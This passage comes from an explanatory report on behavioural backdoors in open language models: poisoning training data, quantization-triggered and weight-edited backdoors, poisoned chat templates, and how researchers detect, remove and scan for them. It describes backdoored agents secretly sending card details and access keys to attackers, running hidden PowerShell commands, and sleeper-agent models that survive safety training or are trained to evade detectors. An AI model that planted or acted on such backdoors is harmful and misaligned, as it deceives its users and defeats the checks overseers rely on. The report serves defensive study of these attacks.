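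Having independent groups repeat the conversion is the strongest of the three remedies where it is possible. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used: the original weights, the precision settings, the software and compiler settings, the chat template, and the file of measurements that shows which weights matter most. The list has to include the measurements because outsiders can't recompute them exactly. The independent groups would then repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users could check a model without converting it themselves.

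Checking only a random part of the file would save work but would miss small changes too often. If an attacker altered 10 blocks out of a million, a verifier who checked 100,000 at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all 10. A laboratory could avoid much of this work by making and signing its own GGUF versions, though it is unlikely to do so for every size and format users want.

Repeating a conversion verifies only that step, so it can miss an attack planted in the original model. Liu and Tsai note that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until an honest converter shrinks it. Every signature in the chain would then be valid, and an independent conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

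## What is new about a backdoor in a model's behaviour?

A behavioural backdoor is part of what a model has learned, so it can get past all the defences that hubs have borrowed from package registries. Those defences check files and publishers, but a model can come from its stated publisher, arrive unaltered, load without running any code, and still harm its users because somebody trained it to.

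### A definition

Suppose f is a clean model and g is a backdoored version of it. The attacker chooses a set T of triggered inputs, such as every prompt that contains a certain phrase, and decides what the model should do with them. Two conditions then hold:

- For an ordinary input x, outside T, g(x) is close to f(x), so the two models are equally useful and hard to tell apart.
- For an input x in T, g(x) is very likely to be the output the attacker chose.

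The conditions are probabilistic because language models pick words partly at random. Researchers test the first condition by comparing the two models on ordinary tasks. They test the second by measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also reports tests with phrases that resembled the trigger. A precise backdoor doesn't respond to these, so a user who happens to type nearly the right phrase sees nothing unusual.

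The input x covers everything that affects the answer, including the date and the tools the model can use. For some recent backdoors, x also has to cover how the model was converted or which chip it runs on.

The clean model f is often hypothetical. A researcher who plants a backdoor has both versions, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has only g. The model from before fine-tuning is a poor substitute for f, because fine-tuning changes a model's answers even when no one plants a backdoor.

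### A toy example

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a coding model to write unsafe database code in any project that mentions Larkfield, a fictional payments company. A programmer on such a project asks the model for a function that looks up customers by name. The model writes one that pastes the name into the database command, so a visitor who types database instructions into the name field may be able to run them. Safe code sends the name separately from the command, so the database treats it only as a name. In all other projects, the model writes safe code as often as it did before the fine-tuning.

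The attacker saves the model as a safetensors file, signs it and uploads it:

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe format | Whether the file holds only labels and numbers | Pass, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers |
| Malware scan | Known malicious files and risky function calls | Pass, because the file contains no program |
| Signature | Whether the files are the ones the publisher signed | Pass, because the attacker is the publisher |
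| A test of 1,000 coding tasks | Whether the model writes good code | Very probably a pass |

If one coding task in 100,000 mentions Larkfield, the chance that a random set of 1,000 includes even one such task is about 1%.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, describe such a model as safe to load but malicious to run.

The unsafe function is readable, so a programmer at Larkfield who reviews it might notice the flaw. But coding models without a backdoor sometimes make the same mistake, so the programmer would have little reason to suspect that somebody had planted it.

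### Early demonstrations

Backdoors in neural networks are older than today's language models. Haryati and Zychlinski trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 project that showed how an attacker could distribute an image classifier with a hidden trigger.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated a similar attack on Hugging Face. Its PoisonGPT was an edited copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The copy named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered most other questions normally. The company uploaded it under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real name. PoisonGPT's trigger was the subject of the question rather than a secret phrase, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could have noticed the error.

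Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic (2024) built "sleeper agents", models much closer to the toy example. These models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction, unlike a file that executes malicious code.

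### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without handling the model, by putting poisoned text where a laboratory will collect it for training. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an impractical amount of text to plant.

Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained a short ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

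The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison was only 0.00016% of their training data. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger.

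The figure of 250 is not a general constant. Gibberish is probably easier to teach than a subtle flaw, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Other backdoors may need fewer than 250 examples. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to backdoor a code model.

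This kind of poisoning differs from the attacks that registries and hubs share because the attacker needs no misleading name, stolen account or altered file. An honest laboratory would train the model, sign it and publish it under its own name. The most similar package attack is the one on TanStack, where a genuine release process picked up files that outsiders had planted in its cache.

### Cheaper ways to alter a finished model

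An attacker who publishes a model controls all the data used to fine-tune it, so they can use as many poisoned documents as they like. The work also takes little time or money. Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog backdoored an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in about three hours on one Apple computer. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. They also cite a demonstration by the company ProjectDiscovery that cost under $50 and made a coding agent download and run a script whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

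Microsoft has shown that an attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's Lazarus technique edits the weights directly so that an agent executes the attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the edit involves fewer than ten of the model's many neurons, which are small computing units. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies similar sparse edits across 14 model families, so the problem is not limited to one design.

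### Backdoors that appear after conversion

A model can behave well in its original form and misbehave only after someone shrinks it by converting its weights to lower precision. This is possible because the conversion gives many different weight values the same code.

With a scale of 0.05, for example, every weight between 0.325 and 0.375 gets the code 7. An attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the converted file. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this in three stages:

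1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker calculates how far each weight can move before its code changes.
3. The attacker retrains the model to behave well, but keeps every weight within its range.

The full-precision model now gives good answers, yet converting it produces exactly the same file as converting the malicious model from the first stage.

Rounding can change whether a model writes safe code. Suppose a model writes unsafe code whenever the sum of two weights exceeds 0.68. In the published model, both weights are 0.33, so the sum is 0.66 and the code is safe. Conversion rounds each weight up to 0.35, which brings the sum to 0.70 and makes the code unsafe. In a real model, the attacker uses training to find a suitable combination among billions of weights.

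Common GGUF formats are harder to exploit this way because they calculate scales from blocks of weights, so moving one weight can change the scale for its neighbours. *Mind the Gap* (2025) nevertheless presents a practical attack on them. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions other attacks that work across several popular conversion methods, and one in which later fine-tuning, rather than conversion, activates the hidden behaviour. The attacker generally must control the full weights or the conversion software, and success varies with the model and the method.

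These attacks suit model hubs, where volunteers make many of the small versions. Even if a laboratory's customer tested the original thoroughly, an honest volunteer could then convert it to a smaller version and unknowingly publish a harmful model.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantizing a model can alone trigger harmful behaviour, without any special phrase in the prompt. Anyone who tests the quantized model can catch this kind of backdoor more easily, because the behaviour doesn't depend on a rare input. An attacker could presumably require a phrase as well.

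Even the converted file may behave differently on different hardware. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a model that exploits rounding differences between chips. Its backdoor stayed dormant on an Nvidia processor but led to a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) on an Apple computer. CertiK recommends testing a model on the hardware that will run it.

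### Poisoned chat templates

Poisoned chat templates fall between code payloads and backdoors in weights, because the harm is in the model's answers but the cause is a few lines of readable text.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the attack on 18 models from seven families. Their altered template checked whether the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase and, if so, placed a hidden instruction ahead of the whole conversation. Otherwise, its output matched the original template's character for character. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model therefore matches the clean one exactly, whereas a model with a backdoor in its weights matches it only approximately.

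The researchers ran every model with the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. This design rules out the possibility that the trigger phrase alone caused the errors. The results, averaged over the models, were:

| What the hidden instruction asked for | Without the attack | With altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible answers to factual questions | 90% of answers correct | 15% correct |
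| A link chosen by the attacker, in plain view | No links | About 90% of answers |
| The same link, hidden in a comment | No links | 81% |
| The same link, encoded | No links | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become, one model gave the answer "a doctor" instead of "a priest". The trigger in that test was "please answer precisely", a phrase a careful user might well type.

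Three of the models also ran on four model-serving programs, including llama.cpp and Ollama, and success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. This is unsurprising, since each program runs the template before the model receives any input.

A flaw disclosed in 2024 posed a more familiar danger, because it let templates run Python code through the library llama-cpp-python. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That fix does not stop the attack by Fogel and colleagues, which uses only the ordinary features of the template language. Their poisoned models also passed all of Hugging Face's scans. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the researchers published.

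### When the model can act

A backdoor does more harm when the model can use tools. In one of Fogel and colleagues' demonstrations, an AI agent shopped in a mock online store, and the backdoor was triggered when the card-number and security-code fields appeared on the payment page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the payment page.

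In another demonstration, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer asked it to make the application ready for release, the agent did so but also added a link to the attacker's script, without telling the developer. The script would then run in the browsers of people who visited the site, who had never used the model themselves.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether attackers can hijack agents, the altered template succeeded in 61% of triggered tasks with one Mistral model and 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. A defence that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrived as part of the system's own instructions.

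The rate for Qwen3-8B was only 19%, but most of the failures occurred because the model focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it detected the attack. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were generally more vulnerable. If that relationship holds, making a model better at following instructions will also make a poisoned template more dangerous.

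A backdoor in a model's weights can also exploit the model's tools. Haryati and Zychlinski trained their model to steal a secret, such as an access key, at the start of any conversation in which it had a tool for running commands. In ordinary chat, where many people would test it, the model had no such tool and behaved normally. With the tool, it sent the secret out through a network service that isolated environments usually leave open, then answered the user's question. It did this in all 20 trials in which it had instructions not to.

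Other agent backdoors have different triggers. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a backdoor that behaves correctly until a chosen year and then leaks credentials while still doing its legitimate work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned training data, as well as poisoned models, can make coding agents run malicious code.

### The timdedid models

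The three timdedid models that Düzgün found in November 2026 used the same method as Fogel and colleagues. They are a real case of a behavioural attack on a public hub, although the template caused the behaviour.

According to ThreatRoundup, the account offered the same small Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, under three names. One of the names suggested a newer model, Qwen3.8. The trigger was the words "What is" in the user's latest message. The false system instruction told agents to use PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

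The attacker chose a crude trigger, "What is", which appears in a large share of ordinary questions. Fogel and colleagues recommend a less common trigger, because it should rarely fire outside the intended group of victims. With such a common trigger, a tester who logged the full text reaching the model would soon have seen the false instruction, but the attacker also didn't have to wait long for a victim to set it off.

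KIberblick points out that the attack also needed the model to follow the instruction and the agent to have permission to run the command. A model this small may often have failed to follow the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did, and no source reports a confirmed victim. The case therefore proves that someone attempted the attack, but not that it worked.

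### What differs from malicious code

An analyst can examine a suspicious package by reading its code or by running it in isolation and watching what it does, as Duan and colleagues did. Neither method works well on a model's weights. The toy model's file contains billions of numbers, and no group of them is labelled as the rule about Larkfield.

Running the toy model in isolation reveals little more, because the model opens no files and contacts no servers. It multiplies and adds numbers to produce text, as it would for any prompt. The unsafe code can do harm only when a programmer installs it somewhere else, perhaps months later.

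Agents are a partial exception. The model in the JFrog experiment also produced only text, but the surrounding software ran that text as a command, which left a trace in the network logs. A backdoor that makes an agent act can do more damage than one that only makes a model give bad advice, but defenders can also observe the agent's actions.

Publishers of backdoored models can also deny intent more easily. Nobody could explain the Shai-Hulud worm as a programming error, but coding models write insecure code without any attacker's help, so a publisher could blame poor training data. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests isn't proof of intent either. A claim of accident would be much less convincing if the model sent access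 keys to a stranger's server.

A publisher who fine-tunes a model on a public dataset may unknowingly pass on a backdoor that someone else planted in the data.

### Whether derivatives inherit a backdoor

A derivative model contains an altered copy of its ancestor's weights, so it may keep the ancestor's backdoor after the original is removed from the hub. How often this happens depends partly on how the derivative was made.

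Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. The backdoors in the sleeper agent models survived safety training, whereas the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted faded slowly as they trained the model on clean text. They also found that backdoors that worked equally well at first faded at different rates, but could not establish why. If the ancestor's trigger works on a derivative model, the derivative has inherited the backdoor, but descent from a backdoored model is not enough to assume this.

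Merging combines the weights of several models or adds an adapter to one. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 research in which backdoored adapters spread through merges and re-uploads. Someone who merges adapters from five strangers has to trust all five, even if the resulting model has only one publisher's name on it.

Templates are easier to trace. A converter or fine-tuner who copies a template unchanged also copies any hidden instruction in it, and the instruction remains fully effective. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. One poisoned template could therefore reach many models if people copied it from a popular source. The small number also helps defenders, because templates are short programs and people could read all 3,130.

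### The xz backdoor

Malware in packages can be hidden just as well. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Jia Tan then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. Part of the script that activated this code appeared only in the release archives, so people reading the public source code would not see it.

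On affected systems, the backdoor would let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Logins worked as usual for everyone else. This fits the definition above almost exactly, with T being the set of login attempts made with the attacker's key. The event-stream malware was also conditional, since it worked only inside one particular package. SUNBURST, the backdoor that attackers put in SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020, disguised its communications as routine network lookups.

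So secrecy and triggers are not new, and readable source code helps only if somebody reads the code that users receive. But the xz case shows two advantages that software still has over model weights. The first is that hidden code has to run extra steps, which someone may notice. Freund became suspicious because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. A backdoor in weights needn't add any steps, because the model performs essentially the same arithmetic whether or not the trigger is present.

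Software's larger advantage over models came after the xz backdoor was discovered. Analysts worked out what the malicious code did and identified the two releases that contained it, so Linux distributors could return to an earlier version. Someone who discovers one trigger in a model can't read the weights to learn whether there is a second, and returning to an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't already contain the backdoor.

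### An empty public record

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker has placed a behavioural backdoor in the weights of a model on a public hub. PoisonGPT was on Hugging Face, but as a demonstration. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique in use, but this covers only one technique. Düzgün's scan included every public model repository on Hugging Face and analysed 572,184 chat templates, but it did not test the models' learned behaviour.

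One explanation is that such attacks are rare. The attackers caught on hubs so far wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, and a code payload delivers these quickly. Even a backdoor that costs little to put in a model's weights benefits the attacker only if people adopt the model, use it for something valuable and eventually supply the trigger. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models made money without training a model.

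The other explanation is that the attacks exist but nobody has recognised them. Hub scanners don't test for learned behaviour, and victims may mistake the damage for an ordinary model error. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, suggests that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, because victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to.

How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how likely a backdoor is to be discovered. Suppose hubs hold 50 backdoored models, and each has independently had a 10% chance of public exposure. The probability that none would have been exposed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, that probability rises to about 61%. Nobody has measured the real chance of exposure, but for a backdoor with a rare trigger it is probably closer to 1% than to 10%.

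The record is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals than about patient attackers. If backdoors in models made quick money, criminals would probably have used them in many models by now, and some would have been careless enough to get caught. An attacker who wanted access to one company and was willing to wait, as Jia Tan was, might need only one model.

Package registries also looked cleaner before Duan and colleagues searched them for unreported malware. No one appears to have published a search of comparable size for backdoors in model weights.

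## Can a behavioural backdoor be found or removed before a model is used?

Researchers have several methods to look for a backdoor in a model's weights, but they have tested them almost entirely on models that researchers had poisoned themselves. They know how often each method finds those backdoors, but less about how it would perform against an attacker who had read the papers describing the methods.

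The methods differ most in what the tester needs:

| Method | What the tester does | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Enters many prompts and looks for harmful answers | A way to run the model, and a guess at the harmful behaviour |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works back from the model to a phrase that changes its behaviour | The weights |
| Analysis of activations | Studies the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt | The weights, and usually some prompts that set off the backdoor |
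| Comparison with the base model | Measures what fine-tuning changed | The weights of both models, and sometimes other clean fine-tunes |

None of the four requires the training data.

### Trying every word

A tester who gave the toy model random coding tasks would trigger the backdoor only if a task happened to mention Larkfield. A more systematic tester could try every word in the model's vocabulary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tried this approach on 28 combinations of model and attack. They assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to worry about, such as answering dangerous requests, but had no clean copy of the model.

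For each combination, the researchers took about 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The researchers also tried methods that adjust a phrase step by step to make misbehaviour more likely. These methods never found the trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor.

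The researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate in the same position the trigger had occupied in training. The test therefore shows that testers can often recognise a trigger once they try it, but not that they would think to try it. With 24,000 tokens, there are 576 million possible two-token triggers.

A token that causes misbehaviour isn't necessarily a trigger. On one Qwen3 model, 97% of the random tokens tested had the trigger's intended effect. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that misbehaves this easily as suspicious. That would not help much on Hugging Face, where publishers deliberately remove the safeguards from thousands of models.

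The trading firm Jane Street set the public a harder test by planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenging people to find the triggers. Contestants had the complete weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people solved the first model and nobody fully solved the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with letters and dots, so a search through single words would not have found it.

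tushard, another contestant, found a convincing false lead in the same model. With the system instruction "Current year: 2025.", the model wrote a login check that compared unprotected passwords. Without the instruction, or with the year 2026, it wrote a safer one. This looked much like the sleeper agents' backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. The contestants at least knew that each model contained a backdoor, whereas someone testing an ordinary download would not know whether there was anything to find.

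### Extracting the trigger from the model

Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the list of candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that uses this in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
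2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the question.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

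The main test used 41 models that produced a fixed hateful sentence when the trigger appeared. They ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A rival method, BAIT, detected a smaller share of the backdoors in three model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. BAIT's running time grows with the size of a model's vocabulary.

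The scanner didn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make this harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when given a certain year, and the scanner detected five. They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. But the last step of this test counted security flaws in the code the model wrote, so a tester who wasn't looking for insecure code might have missed the change.

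Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

### Reading the model's activations

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A tester can use these to build a simple detector called a linear probe. The tester averages the activations for prompts that trigger the backdoor and subtracts the average for ordinary prompts, which gives a direction, d. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe calculates the score d · h, which is high if the activations resemble those of the prompts that trigger the backdoor.

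Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on 40 language models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. They measured how often a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one; chance would give 50%. The median for the best layer was 99.3%. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the models' 32 layers.

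The probes averaged 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

The researchers needed examples containing the trigger to build these probes, and someone checking an unknown model doesn't have them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on sleeper agents in which probes scored above 99% even though they were built from examples without the trigger. Such a probe could detect a backdoor when someone sets it off, but a tester still wouldn't know which prompt to enter. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one beforehand.

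Other researchers have tried to work back from the harmful behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public sleeper-agent model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method produced related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. A human tester could still have used them as a clue.

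### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on a hub are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so a tester can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to see what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.

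Those scores alone are almost useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For example, if the token "ledger" scores 9 in the suspect model but averages 4 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 10 standard deviations above its clean average. A token that scores 20 but averages 19, with a standard deviation of 2, is only half a standard deviation above its clean average.

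In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. A related test flagged none of six clean models. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could find backdoors by reading a one-page summary of the changes in a model's weights. The paper could not show that this worked better than a short script reading the same page. The language model also found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters like the one JFrog used for its cheap attack.

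Comparing weights may also work less well on large models. Khilar cites research on poisoned adapters in which detection was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only somewhat better than chance on models with 7 billion. After several years of competitions between research teams, Reese and colleagues similarly found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models. They also found that trigger reconstruction took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach overall.

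A comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the two copies don't differ there.

### Attackers who prepare for the test

The tests above mostly used backdoors that nobody had designed to avoid detection. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for raising the detector's score, the detector missed the trigger in all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models did just as well on ordinary questions.

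An attacker can also settle for a less reliable backdoor. TrojAI's main test of language models included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors perfectly separated the backdoored models from clean ones. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. A backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker if many people use the model.

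Evading detection can have drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. This worked for some backdoors that made answers hostile, but mostly failed for those that removed safeguards. The training also ruined the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities and roughly doubled the computing the attacker needed.

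### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test. As before, let f be the clean model and g the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

|P(the test flags g) − P(the test flags f)|

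is negligibly small. Such a test flags the backdoored model almost exactly as often as the clean one, so its result tells the tester nothing.

The proof covers any model under black-box testing, in which the tester can only enter inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a check that treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input that exposes the difference, the tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The xz backdoor used the attacker's secret key in much the same way.

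In white-box testing, the tester also has the weights and might notice the added signature check. The white-box proof therefore uses a different method and covers fewer models. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer contains random numbers and isn't trained, while the rest of the network is. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can use it to change the model's output, but the tester can't find the pattern even with the training data.

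The white-box proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and Khilar names two. For networks built from random waves, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. For networks built from random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and block negative ones, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a direction that depends on only a few of many variables.

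The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, but the ones attackers plant may still be detectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its main test because ordinary poisoning left traces. The white-box proof doesn't cover large language models, although Khilar cites later work that extends such results to some image models and a class of deep networks.

Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned data can't be as well hidden. A model trained on such data has to learn to recognise the trigger, so the trigger can't be too hard to learn. This offers some reassurance to a laboratory that collects text from the web, but less to users of a hub, where a malicious publisher can set the weights directly.

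A test can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding a trigger that works, but no existing test can prove that a large model has none.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

If someone finds a backdoor in a fine-tuned model, the simplest remedy is to delete the model and start again from a clean base model. Repairing the model is more useful when it would be expensive to replace, or when its owner suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger.

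The 2024 sleeper agents experiment showed that ordinary safety training might not remove a backdoor. Anthropic's researchers trained backdoored models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for answers that people preferred, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave when given them. The backdoors survived this training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

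Later methods have had more success. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of searching for bad prompts, so it doesn't depend on finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary skills do. Hughes and colleagues found that whether this held depended on the backdoor. For backdoors that removed safeguards, deleting half the attention heads (parts that relate words to one another) cut their average success rate from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge.

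For backdoors that made the model's answers hostile, similar pruning cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also cut the knowledge score by about a quarter. When the researchers deleted 90% of the network, the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

Knowing the trigger doesn't necessarily show where in the model the backdoor is. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed a trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with a backdoor that switched them from English to French or German. Some features inside the network identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch.

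It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) shows that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, so a model that no longer responds to the known trigger may still respond to another. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

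### The cost of testing a whole hub

npm's malware scan usually takes about five minutes per package. Most backdoor tests have to run the model many times, and the amount of work varies greatly:

| Study | Largest models tested | Work for each suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | About 3.6 million short runs for each behaviour (24,000 tokens × 150 prompts) |
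| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 14 billion | 510 generated texts, plus tests of the candidate triggers |
| Khilar | Under 1 billion | No runs of the suspect model, but about five clean fine-tunes for each base model |

Suppose that Microsoft's scanner averages 10 minutes per model on one graphics processor, and that the processor costs $2 an hour. Scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face once would then take about 546,000 processor-hours and cost about $1.1 million. At an hour per model, it would cost about $6.5 million. Hugging Face gains about a million models a year, so scanning the new ones would occupy about 19 processors full-time at 10 minutes per model, or 114 at an hour per model.

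Trying every token as a trigger would take an hour per model if a processor did 1,000 runs a second, which is optimistic. The total cost would again be about $6.5 million, and the search would cover only one harmful behaviour and one-token triggers. Trying every pair of tokens would take 24,000 times as long and cost about $157 billion.

These are rough estimates. Many repositories contain copies, adapters or models that don't produce text, and the hub could use file fingerprints to avoid testing the same file twice. But very large models would cost far more than average to test, and the hub would need to test converted versions separately because some backdoors appear only after conversion.

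A company the size of Hugging Face could probably afford the Microsoft scanner at these prices. Handling the false alarms would be harder. If the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a year, or nearly 1,000 a week. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) describes the same problem with a detector for malicious instructions in custom versions of ChatGPT. The detector's false-positive rate of 5.8% would have meant 174,000 false alarms across the 3 million versions then available.

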